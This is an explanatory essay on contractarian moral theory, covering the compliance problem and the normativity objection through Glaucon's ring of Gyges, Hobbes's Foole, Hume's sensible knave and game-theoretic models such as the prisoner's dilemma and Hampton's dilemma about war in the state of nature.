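# The compliance problem and the normativity objection to contractarian moral theory

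## What a contract theory of morality claims

Contractarianism is the view that moral norms get their force from what rational, self-interested people would agree to. On this view, theft is wrong, roughly, because such people would accept a rule against it as long as others accepted it too. The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*. In *Contractarianism*, Moehler retells the passage in which the character Glaucon describes morality as a compromise. People would most like to do wrong without being punished and would least like to suffer wrong without redress, so they give up the first to avoid the second. Thomas Hobbes gave the idea its modern form in *Leviathan* (1651), and David Gauthier developed the most influential recent version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

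Critics of contract theories have focused on two objections. The first, the compliance problem, is that people who have good reason to agree to a rule may have no good reason to keep it once others are keeping it. The second, the normativity objection, is that even if they do have such a reason, it may be the wrong kind, since it is based on their own advantage rather than the concern for others that morality requires. The strength of each objection depends on what a contract theory assumes about people and the situation in which they agree.

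### The starting situation and the parties

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, the two basic elements of a social contract theory are a description of the situation in which people make the agreement and a description of those people.

Hobbes called the starting situation the state of nature. It must contain scarcity or some other ground for competition, which creates the need for rules, and a possible gain from cooperation, which gives people a reason to want them. It also fixes the no-agreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The economist James Buchanan illustrates the importance of this point in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). Two people, A and B, live in anarchy and end up with 10 and 2 units of goods, after subtracting what each spends on defence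 and plunder. They agree to disarm, and now have 15 and 7. Each has gained 5, but A still has more than twice as much as B because A had more in anarchy. If A later comes to think that a return to anarchy would leave them with 6 each, A may accept a new division of 13 and 9 to keep the peace. Because the terms depend on the no-agreement point, contractarians argue at length about which no-agreement points a moral theory may use.

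Contractarians assume that the parties are instrumentally rational, meaning that they choose what best satisfies their own preferences, whatever those are. A person who wants above all to feed strangers can therefore be instrumentally rational. Moehler stresses that self-interest is a further assumption, which contractarians make in stronger or weaker forms. Hobbes, for example, took self-interest to be the dominant human motive but allowed for others.

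Gauthier assumes that the parties have non-tuistic preferences, meaning they take no interest in the interests of those they deal with. Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, credits the idea to the economist Philip Wicksteed and notes that it is weaker than John Rawls's requirement that people take no interest in one another's interests at all. A merchant who drives a hard bargain to pay her daughter's school fees or fund a famine charity meets Wicksteed's condition as long as she doesn't care how the buyer fares.

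Donald Hubin objected even to this weaker assumption, arguing that real people do care about those they deal with and so may be unwilling to comply with a bargain made as if they didn't. Susan Dimock replied, in effect, that if affection is allowed into the bargain, the other side can exploit it. She was thinking especially of women, whom many cultures train from childhood to put other people's welfare first. I find no easy way around this trade-off in the contractarian literature. Leaving fellow feeling out protects generous people from bad terms, but it also makes the people who agree to the contract less like those who are supposed to live by it.

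### Contractarians and contractualists

Two different projects go by the name of social contract theory. Contractarians follow Hobbes in holding that moral norms rest on agreement among self-interested, instrumentally rational people. Gauthier, Buchanan and Jan Narveson are the usual modern examples. In a passage that Sanders quotes in *Contracting Justice*, Narveson describes moral principles as rules that everyone has good reason to want everyone to act on. Buchanan tries, as far as he can, to derive social order from self-interest "without resort to external norms".

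Contractualists follow Kant. Rawls and T. M. Scanlon hold that moral principles must be justifiable to each person as an equal. In Rawls's account, reasonable people want to cooperate on fair terms for the sake of fairness, and would want this even if they had nothing to fear from each other.

Rawls is easy to mistake for a contractarian because the people who choose principles in his theory also look after their own interests. But they choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society, and Rawls imposes that condition because he already regards people as free and equal. His starting situation therefore includes a moral assumption. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, rejects the veil. His parties know their own talents and interests, and each must find the bargain worthwhile given who she is. The labels are still rough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia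 of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* entry warns that theories within each camp often differ as much as the camps do.

Contractarians start from the thinner, Hobbesian assumptions mainly because they want to answer someone who does not already care about morality. This sceptic sees that morality would require her to act against her own aims, and asks why she should pay attention to it. Telling her that fair-minded people would accept the rule doesn't help, since she may not be fair-minded. Self-interest, by contrast, is what Margaret Moore, writing about Gauthier, calls an unproblematic motive. If contractarians can show that moral rules serve the sceptic's own interests, they have turned "why be moral?" into the less troubling "why be rational?"

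Other reasons for the approach have nothing to do with sceptics. Moehler's main argument is that means-end reasoning may be the only kind that everyone shares in a society with deep moral disagreement. Also, rules that hold up among selfish people will hold up when only a few people are selfish.

Gerald Gaus and others reply that this can produce rules for the wrong population. If most people can rely on trust, arrangements designed for people who cannot will seem silly and wasteful to them. The reply seems right, though it does not undermine the answer to the sceptic. It means that a successful answer to her would not necessarily be the best account of morality for everyone else.

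### Actual and hypothetical agreement

David Hume objected to theories that rest on a historical social contract, arguing that the consent of our ancestors does not bind us. Most contract theorists have therefore turned to hypothetical agreement, which people would make under stated conditions but have not made. There are exceptions, such as Harman (2009), who in *Rationality in Agreement* defends a version based on actual agreement.

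Gauthier's bargain is hypothetical, and he idealizes it in two ways. The parties choose before any social structure exists, so that nobody can use advantages society has given them. Ideally rational representatives do the bargaining, so that skill at haggling makes no difference.

Ronald Dworkin objects to all such theories on the ground that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. The standard defence concedes that the contract does not bind anyone as a promise does, and treats it as a thought experiment about reasons. Imagined people in a specified situation choose certain rules, and real people have reason to endorse and follow those rules to the extent that they share the imagined people's reasons. The defence therefore depends on how far those reasons are shared, and a real person may share the reason for wanting a rule to exist but still lack a reason to follow it on a particular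 occasion.

Actually signing a contract would not obviously solve the compliance problem. Buchanan argues that the strictly economic motive to default is the same for someone who made the agreement in person, someone who inherited it, and someone who lives under no agreement. Having given one's word matters ethically, he thinks, but a contractarian who wants to explain ethics cannot simply assume a duty to keep it.

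### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma formalizes the motive to default. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners, in which each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses.

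Gauthier uses lighthouses to illustrate a related difficulty. Shipowners build too few of them because a ship can steer by the light even if its owner hasn't paid for it. Suppose two shipowners agree to share the upkeep of a lamp, each buying the oil for half the nights of the year. Half a year's oil costs 3 units, and half a year's light is worth 2 units to each owner. If both keep the agreement, each gets light worth 4 for a cost of 3, a gain of 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one buys oil, the buyer gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2.

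It is convenient to put these values on a scale from 0 to 1, by adding 1 to each and dividing by 3. Nothing of substance changes, because payoffs of this kind work like temperatures: the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The payoffs to the first owner are then:

| | Second owner cooperates | Second owner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner cooperates** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **First owner defects** | 1 | 1/3 |

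Defecting raises the first owner's payoff by 1/3 whatever the second owner does, from 2/3 to 1 if the second owner cooperates and from 0 to 1/3 if the second owner defects. The second owner faces the same payoffs, so if both follow this reasoning, each ends up with 1/3 when both could have had 2/3 by cooperating.

The two gains from defecting need not be equal. In Gauthier's coin game, a player gains $1 by defecting against a cooperator and $4 by defecting against a defector, but the dilemma is the same. The dilemma can also involve more than two players. Gauthier imagines ten people who can each pay $5 for a unit of a public good that gives all ten a benefit of $1 each. If everyone pays, each person comes out $5 ahead. But whatever the others do, each person is $4 better off not paying, and if everyone reasons this way, they all get nothing.

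Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing course alone. It is not Pareto-optimal, because mutual cooperation would be better for both. Each shipowner would get 2/3 instead of 1/3, which gives them a reason to make an agreement. But an agreement alone leaves every payoff in the table unchanged, including the extra 1/3 for defecting.

### Will people comply, should they, and for what reason?

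Gauthier defines a rational morality as a set of constraints that it is rational for people "to agree and comply with". The word "comply" raises three questions that discussions of contractarianism often treat as one.

One question is whether people will in fact keep the agreement. This is about behaviour, so evidence can bear on it. Glaucon, for example, predicted that anyone with a ring of invisibility would steal.

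Whether people have sufficient reason to keep an agreement is a separate question from whether they do keep it. Hobbes's Foole holds that breaking a covenant can be reasonable when it benefits the person who breaks it. This is a claim about reasons, so a survey of how often people break covenants would not refute it. Similarly, a shipowner might buy oil every year out of habit when he would do better not to, or have excellent reason to buy it but be too lazy to do so.

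Buchanan uses invented numbers to illustrate how compliance can fall even though the economic motive to default was there all along. In the generation that made the contract, 0.001 percent of behaviour violates it. Their children feel less bound by terms they never accepted, and some of them could expect better terms if they renegotiated, so the figure rises to 0.01 percent under the same enforcement.

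The remaining question is whether a person's reason for complying is a moral one. Suppose the harbour authority starts fining any owner who lets the lamp go out, and the fine exceeds the price of the oil. Both owners now have sufficient reason to buy the oil, and probably will. But neither needs to care whether the other's crew drowns. An owner who forgot his turn would have reason to be annoyed with himself for wasting money, but it is harder to say why he should feel guilty.

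The compliance problem covers both whether people will comply and whether they have sufficient reason to do so. The normativity objection, which the philosopher Nicholas Southwood pressed in 2010, concerns whether that reason is a moral one. Moehler notes that contractualists can explain the reason to comply more easily, because their parties share moral ideals from the outset, and the ideals that justify a rule also give people a reason to follow it. Contractarians have to supply the reason to comply separately, from premises that the sceptic already accepts.

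## The compliance problem

Critics argue that contractarians cannot always supply a reason to comply, and they need only assumptions that contractarians themselves make:

1. It is rational for a person to do whatever best satisfies her own preferences.
2. Agreeing to a norm can best satisfy her preferences, because she gains more from other people's restraint than she loses by her own.
3. Once the others are complying, breaking the norm can satisfy her preferences better still.
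4. So a person can have reason to agree to a norm without having reason to comply with it.

Contractarians can't easily give up the first premise, which is their account of rationality, or the second, which explains why they expect anyone to agree. The lighthouse example illustrates the third, since a shipowner whose partner will buy oil regardless does better by leaving the lamp dark on his own nights.

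The argument requires only that such cases exist, so it isn't refuted by showing that people usually benefit from keeping agreements. But its conclusion is also fairly modest, because the argument would still be sound if people had good reason to comply nearly all the time.

The third premise holds only where other people's compliance does not depend on hers. If the second owner stops buying oil the first time the lamp goes out, the first owner could lose years of light for one night's saving. Punishment and repeated dealings work this way. Gauthier instead revises the first premise, arguing that a rational person can be disposed to cooperate even when she would gain more by defecting.

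According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each party can expect the other to cheat, and an agreement that both expect to fail is worth little to either. Jean Hampton developed a related worry into a dilemma in which whatever causes conflict before the contract also causes people to breach it afterward.

### Glaucon and the ring of Gyges

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon defends a view he says he does not hold so that he can hear Socrates refute it. He tells a story about one of the king of Lydia's shepherds, who climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. The shepherd discovers that turning the ring's setting towards his palm makes him invisible. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

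Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and claims that both men would behave the same way. He concludes that people are just only under constraint. He adds that if a man refused to use the ring, everyone would privately think him a fool but praise him in public, because they are afraid of suffering injustice themselves. If he is right, people can sincerely want a norm to exist, and recommend it to one another, without any of them having reason to follow it when no one is watching.

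Glaucon also says that a man strong enough to do wrong with impunity would be mad to make the compact. That is a separate difficulty, since such a man has no reason even to agree. The shepherd is a better example of the compliance problem because, before he found the ring, he was as vulnerable as anyone else and had as much to gain from a rule against killing.

In his other thought experiment, Glaucon compares a perfectly unjust man whom everyone believes to be just with a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. The unjust man gets public office, a good marriage and profitable partnerships, while the just man is whipped, racked and finally crucified. The comparison separates the rewards of being just from the rewards of seeming just. A contractarian who points out that dishonesty could ruin someone's good name has given her a reason to seem honest, which is a reason to be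 honest only so far as other people can tell the difference.

Socrates answers that justice is a kind of mental health and so is part of happiness. This would give the ring-bearer a reason to act justly, but Moehler points out that Socrates relies on metaphysical assumptions that are hard to prove. A sceptic who has accepted only that she should pursue her own aims has no obvious reason to accept those assumptions.

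### Hobbes's Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes presents a similar challenge that involves no magic. His third law of nature is that people should perform the covenants they have made. The Foole accepts that covenants exist, that people sometimes break them, and that breaking them is called "injustice". But he thinks each person has to look after his own preservation and contentment, so he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable. The most dramatic case is an heir who kills his father for the crown and, once king, no longer needs to fear what others say or do.

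Hobbes makes his dispute with the Foole harder to win by narrowing it. He sets aside mutual promises made with no assurance that either party will perform, since he does not count these as valid covenants. In the disputed cases, the other party has already performed or some power will make him perform, so the Foole can't say that he is protecting himself against being cheated. Gregory Kavka calls this kind of breach an offensive violation, because the violator takes advantage of people who have kept their side.

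Hobbes can't easily reply that duty outweighs self-interest either. He defines a law of nature as a rule of reason that forbids people to do what is destructive to their own lives. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf 2009) observes that this definition makes Hobbes's morality compatible with prudence. If breaking a covenant really did serve the Foole's preservation, it would be unclear why a law of nature should forbid it. Some interpreters, such as William Connolly, think Hobbes lets the duty to keep covenants override self-interest when the two conflict, but most think he holds that they never conflict.

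Hobbes replies in two steps. He first argues that whether an action is reasonable depends on what the agent could foresee. Someone who does something that tends to destroy him, and then profits from an accident he could not have expected, has still acted unreasonably.

He then argues that breaking covenants does tend to destroy the person who breaks them. Without a common power to keep the peace, nobody can survive on his own strength, so everyone needs allies. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can get into a society, or stay in one, only if its members misjudge him. He cannot reasonably rely on their mistakes for his security, and if they throw him out he will die. Hobbes argues similarly that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does succeed, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

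### A secret and profitable breach

On this account, anyone who breaks a covenant is betting that other people will make mistakes. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, presents Kavka's objection as the most compelling. Kavka argues that breaking a covenant is rational if the risk of discovery is small enough and the gain large enough.

Let *G* be what a person gains from an undetected breach, *L* what she loses if she is caught, and *p* the probability that she is caught. The breach has a positive expected payoff when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If being cast out of society means a loss of 1,000 units, a breach that gains 50 is worth the risk when the chance of discovery is below 1 in 21, and one that gains 500 is worth it when the chance is below 1 in 3.

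Hobbes might answer that the loss is death, which no gain can offset. But this argument is too strong, because it would also make it unreasonable to risk death at sea for a profit.

A breach may be secret, happen only once and be highly profitable. For example, a merchant has received a valuable cargo on credit. The seller has died, the only record of the debt has burnt, and the heirs don't know the debt exists. The merchant has always paid his debts before, and he will never have such an opportunity again. If he does not pay, he will be rich for life.

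Hobbes's reply has little force here. The merchant hasn't declared anything, so no allies have grounds to expel him, and nobody will learn from his example. He is relying on the heirs' ignorance, but he has excellent evidence of it, so he isn't counting on an unforeseeable accident. Hobbes could fairly say that the merchant can't be certain, and that people tend to overrate their ability to keep secrets. But these are reasons to raise the estimate of *p*, and if the gain is large enough, the breach could still be in his interest even when that estimate is quite high.

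Robson imagines a man with three months to live who can cheat on a contract without detection and spend the money on something he finds deeply meaningful. He grants that the man seems justified as far as prudence goes. But he argues that Hobbes was concerned with the policy of secretly breaking covenants whenever it pays, over a long life.

A policy is riskier than a single act. Someone who takes a 2 percent risk of discovery fifty times has about a 64 percent chance of being caught at least once. Robson adds psychological harms that don't depend on being caught. Early breaches cause deep guilt, which accumulates. If the person becomes desensitized to it, he is likely to cheat more often and so run a greater risk of being caught. He may also come to believe that others are as untrustworthy as he is, and find it hard to live among them.

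These are good reasons not to become a habitual cheat, and Robson claims only that they make the policy irrational for more people than Hobbes's own argument does. They apply less well to someone who cheats very rarely. The merchant could default only when the gain is enormous and discovery almost impossible, which might happen once in his lifetime. Guilt would give him a reason not to default if he felt it, but a contractarian who relies on guilt assumes a moral feeling that the sceptic may not have.

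### Which Foole was Hobbes answering?

Kinch Hoekstra has argued that Hobbes never meant to show that every secret breach is unreasonable. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, describes Hoekstra's distinction between a Silent Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice, and an Explicit Foole, who says so aloud. Hoekstra adds a Flagrant Foole, whose injustice is so blatant that it amounts to a declaration. He thinks Hobbes was mainly answering people who profess injustice openly, in words or by flagrant acts.

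Hobbes's wording supports this reading, since the man who can expect no help is the one who "declares he thinks it reason to deceive those that help him". It also makes the reply much stronger, because announcing that you will betray your allies when it suits you is a bad way to keep them.

Other passages are harder to fit. Hobbes adds that whoever breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks he may reasonably do so, which seems to treat every breach as a declaration. Springborg points out that Hobbes is adapting a psalm about a fool who denies God in his heart, and that he mentions the tongue only after the heart, and with the word "sometimes". She also notes that Hobbes calls the fool *insipiens* in the Latin *Leviathan*, which she takes to mean a madman bent on his own ruin. Hoekstra had traced the English word "fool" to the Latin for a windbag.

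Peter Hayes, replying to Hoekstra, held that only the silent fool is worth arguing against. This is inconclusive as an objection to Hoekstra's history, since Hobbes may have had good political reasons to worry about people who preached disobedience, but it seems right about contractarianism. Robson observes that openly professing injustice can only make it less prudent, so an argument that worked against the secret cheat would also work against the open one, but the converse doesn't hold. If Hoekstra is right, Hobbes has a good answer to the open cheat but none to a secret cheat like the merchant.

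### Hume's sensible knave

Hume's sensible knave is a more ordinary figure than the merchant, whose opportunity is unusual enough that a contractarian might hope such cases are too rare to matter. In the conclusion (section 9) of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that virtue is generally in a person's own interest, but allows a possible exception for justice. Although society could not survive without respect for property, a sensible knave may think that a particular dishonest act will add considerably to his fortune without doing society much damage. He accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but thinks the wisest person is one who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

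Unlike Plato's Gyges, Hume's knave has no magic ring and does not want to be king. He wants the institution of property to continue, since he owns things too, and he is right that one more small fraud won't destroy it. Asking him what would happen if everyone behaved as he does would be useless, because his behaviour won't cause everyone to do so. He also protects his reputation by keeping the rules most of the time.

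Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. He says that honest people feel an antipathy to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and that they value peace of mind and being able to look back on their own conduct with satisfaction. He also predicts that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation will eventually meet a temptation too strong for them and lose everyone's trust. Even if they are never caught, he thinks they have given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

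The prediction about temptation is empirical, and is presumably true of some knaves and false of others. The rest of Hume's answer depends on what a person cares about. An honest woman who would be miserable after cheating has a self-interested reason not to cheat, but a knave who would feel fine lacks that reason, and Hume doesn't claim otherwise.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Gauthier, who had discussed the Foole, the knave and the Lydian shepherd together in *Three against Justice* (1982), took the knave to show that human society lacks any moral foundation. Annette Baier replied that people who are not knaves have a different psychology, so it is in their own true interest to go on abhorring secret dishonesty. She argued that Hume's account of justice presupposes his account of human nature, including the natural social virtues, and that Gauthier should not have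 separated the two.

Baier's reply seems a good defence of Hume. It is less useful to a contractarian, because it works only for people who already hate dishonesty and so does not answer the sceptic.

### Practices, dispositions and acts

The knave shows that "a reason to be just" can mean a reason to want a practice to exist, a reason to become disposed to follow it, or a reason to follow it now.

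The knave has reason to want property and promising to exist, and it makes sense for him to support courts that enforce them. It doesn't follow that he has reason to become honest, because these practices will survive his dishonesty. But he may have other reasons to become honest. If people can judge character reasonably well, honest men will get offers of partnership that he won't. And if moderate cheats tend to become reckless ones, he may be safer if he never cheats at all.

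Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, reads Hobbes's reply to the Foole as an incompletely worked-out claim that it is sometimes prudent to prevent yourself from being fully prudent in future. Hobbes would then need to show only that people do better over their lives by making themselves unable to commit any breach, not that every breach is a bad bet.

Even if it is rational to adopt a disposition, the acts it produces may not be rational. The merchant may have been wise to become honest when he was young, since honesty got him credit, but now it will cost him a fortune. If he pays the heirs because he can't act out of character, that explains why he pays but doesn't show that he has reason to. Similarly, it can be reasonable to take a sleeping pill that then causes someone to sleep through a fire alarm, but this doesn't make it reasonable to sleep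 through fire alarms. Gauthier disagrees in the case of cooperation, holding that acts which express a rational disposition are themselves rational.

Hobbes himself distinguishes just persons from just actions. A righteous man remains righteous despite a few unjust acts that come from sudden passion or error, while an unrighteous man who refrains from injustice out of fear remains unrighteous, because the apparent benefit to himself guides his will. This is awkward for the reply to the Foole. If the Foole is convinced and keeps his covenants only because he fears exclusion, Hobbes would have to say that he acts justly but is not a just man.

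### Some reason or sufficient reason

A contractarian could try to make the problem easier by claiming only that everyone always has some reason to comply, even if it isn't a sufficient one. Pope, in *Is Contractarianism Serious (Or Just Clever)?*, explains that Narveson is drawn to contractarianism largely because it fits what he regards as a platitude, that if people have a moral obligation to do something, then everyone has a reason to do it. That reason need not be sufficient. The merchant has some reason to pay the heirs, because there is a small chance that a copy of the record exists, even though a fortune outweighs that reason. Contractarians have a much better chance of defending this weaker claim.

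Moehler sets the standard higher, holding that a moral theory should give people sufficient reasons to comply. One argument for the lower standard is that few moral theories can show every wrongdoer to be irrational, so it may be unfair to demand this of contractarians alone. Another is that a society can get by if most people have sufficient reason to comply most of the time.

But under the lower standard, the Foole and the knave can both accept that they have some reason to be honest and carry on as before, because they have a stronger reason to be dishonest on the occasions that interest them. If a person's reason to comply can be outweighed by her reason to cheat, then immoral conduct is sometimes rational, and contractarians can no longer turn "why be moral?" into "why be rational?".

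The lower standard might suit a contractarian who relies on education. The first generation would only need to appear to follow the rules whenever a child was watching, so that the children grew up to follow them without calculating. Many adults might have sufficient reason to do this, since it requires so little of them. It could well increase compliance, but it would do so by giving the children a new motive, and it would leave the adults free to cheat in private. A child who later wondered whether to keep a burdensome promise that nobody else remembered would still need a reason to keep it, and her upbringing would not have given her one that a sceptic has to accept.

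## The dilemma between passions and rationality

The Foole and the knave both live among people who mostly keep their agreements. Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), considers an earlier stage at which nobody cooperates yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her dilemma as follows:

1. People in the state of nature fight either because of their passions or because they calculate that fighting pays.
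2. If they fight because of their passions, they will still have those passions after the contract, and so they will breach it.
3. If they fight because they calculate, they will still calculate after the contract, and breaching it will pay for the same reason that fighting did.
4. So they will breach the contract in either case.

The knave makes only occasional exceptions to compliance, but if Hampton's argument is sound, breach will be as common after the contract as fighting was before it. This is awkward for Hobbes because he needs the state of nature to be bad enough for people to want a sovereign. The stronger he makes the causes of war, the harder it is to explain how people could end it by agreement.

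### Two explanations of the war

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from the rough equality of human beings in body and mind. Even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with the help of allies. He then names three causes of quarrel. Competition leads people to attack one another for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation.

Readers who favour the rationality account rely on competition and diffidence. As Piirimäe explains in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2006), power in Hobbes's sense is relative, so a man's power protects him only if rivals who want the same things have less. Even people who want only security must therefore keep acquiring more. Each knows that the others are in the same position, and nobody can guard against every plot, so the safest course is to strike first, which Hobbes calls anticipation.

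Readers who favour the passions account rely on Hobbes's remarks about glory, which he says leads men to use violence over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", or any other sign that someone undervalues them. In chapter 14 he adds that whoever performs first in a bargain has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain "ambition, avarice, anger and other Passions" unless people also fear some coercive power.

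*La interpretación de Jean Hampton del conflicto en el estado de naturaleza* (Plata Pineda, 2016) explains why Hampton rejects both accounts. She thinks the desire for glory could not produce a war as general as Hobbes needs. The rationality account fits badly with his reply to the Foole, where he claims that keeping covenants is reasonable. If people deal with one another often and indefinitely, keeping a bargain is in their interest because it shows future partners that they can expect the same again. But then there would be no general war and no need for a sovereign.

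Defenders of the rationality account could reply that people deal with each other only a limited number of times. In a series of prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round, rational players defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Hampton answers that nobody in the state of nature could know how many dealings lay ahead, let alone know that everyone else knew it. Another suggestion is that a few mad people frighten everyone else into fighting. She accepts that this could start a war, but it doesn't explain how the mad people later come to accept the laws of nature.

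### Can passion and calculation be separated?

Most of the fighting Hobbes describes involves both passion and calculation, which the first premise treats as alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists fear among the passions, while Plata Pineda puts distrust in the rationality account. A frightened man who strikes first because he has calculated that it is safest could fit either account. Instrumental reasoning is always about how to satisfy some desire, and the desire for glory can itself be sensible. Piirimäe points out that for Hobbes a reputation for power is a kind of power, since people are less likely to attack someone they think will fight back.

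Piirimäe uses numbers to show how a passion can create a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, two people get 4 each from mutual peace and 2 each from war. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the victim gets 1, so peace is the best outcome for both. But if each cares about glory, and gives half the weight to his own payoff and half to his payoff minus the other's, mutual peace is worth 2 to each and attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 2.5. War is worth 1, and being the victim is worth −0.5. Attacking is now better whatever the other does. With these payoffs, any weight above one third on the difference has the same effect.

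The example is compatible with the first premise if "or" allows for both causes at once. But it suggests that passions often help determine what each outcome is worth, while calculation determines what to do about it.

### Shortsightedness and disagreement

Hampton's own explanation is shortsightedness. People in the state of nature would benefit from cooperating over many dealings, but some treat each dealing as if it were the only one. Zenzinger, in *Critical Notice*, a review of her book, distinguishes two kinds of shortsighted people, using labels he credits to Ann Cudd. The cognitively shortsighted don't realize that they are in a repeated game, or can't work out what follows from it. The affectively shortsighted realize it but discount the future so heavily that they act no differently. Everyone else is prudent, but prudent people can't be sure whom they are dealing with, so they protect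 themselves by refusing to cooperate. Hampton finds support in *De Cive*, an earlier work in which Hobbes complains that men "greedily prefer the present good" to the future.

Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that on this account violence breaks out only when foolish people are involved, which Hobbes never seems to say. The objection is a little unfair to Hampton, because two prudent people who each suspect the other of being shortsighted would also fight. But her account does require some shortsighted people for the rest to fear. Piirimäe complains more generally that Hampton discusses what Hobbes "meant to say" instead of what he wrote.

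Shortsightedness only partly resolves Hampton's own dilemma. Prudent people would stop fighting if they had less to fear, but a shortsighted man will still be shortsighted after the contract. An immediate penalty could nevertheless change his conduct without improving his foresight, since someone who ignores a benefit ten years away may still notice a constable standing next to him.

In *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, Arash Abizadeh (2011) argues that the primary source of war is disagreement, because people read contempt into it and become irrationally angry. He denies that war arises mainly from scarcity, selfishness or natural aggression. The article *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes’s Disagreement Theory of War* adds that by the time of *Leviathan* Hobbes had abandoned his earlier argument that war comes mainly from vainglorious people who want to dominate others.

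Anger at a slight is a passion, but Abizadeh's explanation may not fall under the second premise, because a contract could remove many of the occasions for anger without making people any less touchy. If everyone agreed to let one judge settle disputed questions, they would have fewer open disagreements to resent. However, the losing side may take the judge's ruling as another insult.

### What has to persist after the contract

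Hobbes himself gives a reason to doubt the second premise at the end of chapter 13, where he says that the way out of the state of nature lies partly in the passions and partly in reason. The passions that incline people to peace are fear of death, desire for the things a comfortable life requires, and hope of getting them by work.

Fear thus causes both war and peace. Before the contract, a man attacks his neighbour because he fears him. Afterwards he is still afraid, but he may fear the sovereign more, so he leaves his neighbour alone. Greed could also lead to peace where honest work pays better than plunder. The premise is more plausible for anger and glory, since Hobbes says that most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. Such a man may kill someone over an insult even if he expects to hang for it.

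The third premise has a similar weakness. Someone who still calculates after the contract will reach the same conclusion only if the payoffs and her expectations lead to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, changing her expectations is not enough, because defecting gives her a higher payoff even against a partner who is certain to cooperate.

Expectations matter more in an assurance game, where each player does best by cooperating with a cooperator and worst by cooperating with a defector. Schaefer and Sohn report that Moehler thinks people face this problem in Hobbes's state of nature, and that the compliance problem arises only after they have founded a society. Piirimäe finds similar preferences in Hobbes's reply to the Foole, because Hobbes treats a man as unreasonable if he would rather exploit others than live in peace with them. If people fight only because they distrust one another, and the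 contract gives them good grounds for trust, they can keep it while still calculating what is in their interest.

### An example of distrust

To see how much trust they need, suppose that a shipowner who lets down a faithful partner loses that partner's help in port. This reduces his payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 1 to 1/2. The other payoffs are the same as in the original lighthouse example:

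| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner cooperates** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Owner defects** | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Let *q* be the chance that the partner cooperates. The owner's expected payoff is 2*q*/3 if he cooperates and *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/3 if he defects. The difference is *q*/2 − 1/3, so cooperating is better only when *q* is more than 2/3, and the two are equally good when *q* is exactly 2/3.

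If just over a third of the population will defect, and prudent people can't tell who will, no prudent person will cooperate. Suppose 35 percent are shortsighted and will defect. Even if everyone else cooperated, a prudent person would expect about 0.433 from cooperating and 0.442 from defecting. Everyone therefore defects and gets 1/3, although nearly two-thirds of them would have cooperated with a partner they trusted.

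Cooperation can also fail when the shortsighted group is much smaller. Suppose that only a fifth of people are shortsighted, but each prudent person believes that a quarter of the other prudent people are too nervous to cooperate. She then puts the chance of meeting a cooperator at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is too low for her to cooperate. If all the prudent people reason this way, they all defect, and each has overestimated how many of the others would cooperate.

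An agreement would solve this problem if it raised *q* far enough. But a promise by itself is weak evidence of what someone will do. A man who intends to defect gets 1/2 if his partner cooperates and 1/3 if she doesn't, so he has a reason to promise whatever will persuade her to cooperate.

### How few aggressors a war needs

In some recent formal models, war can break out with far fewer aggressors than a third of the population. Schaefer and Sohn describe a computer simulation that Peter Vanderschraaf published in 2006, in which people with varied preferences meet at random and learn from experience which strategy works best. If even a tiny proportion are dominators, who would rather conquer a peaceful neighbour than live at peace with him, moderate people also tend to end up striking first. Without dominators, the peaceful state is stable.

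Hun Chung (2015) reached a similar result by proof instead of simulation. In his model, people are unsure whether they face a dominator or a moderate. War is the only equilibrium if there are enough dominators, or if people place an arbitrarily high value on their own lives. Schaefer and Sohn find the second condition implausible because people who valued their lives that highly would never take even a slight risk to help anyone.

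Their own "trust-unravelling" model does not need dominators. Two people each get $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. People also dislike unequal outcomes, some more than others, so each person's utility is her own payoff minus α times the gap between the two payoffs. Neither person can observe the other's α.

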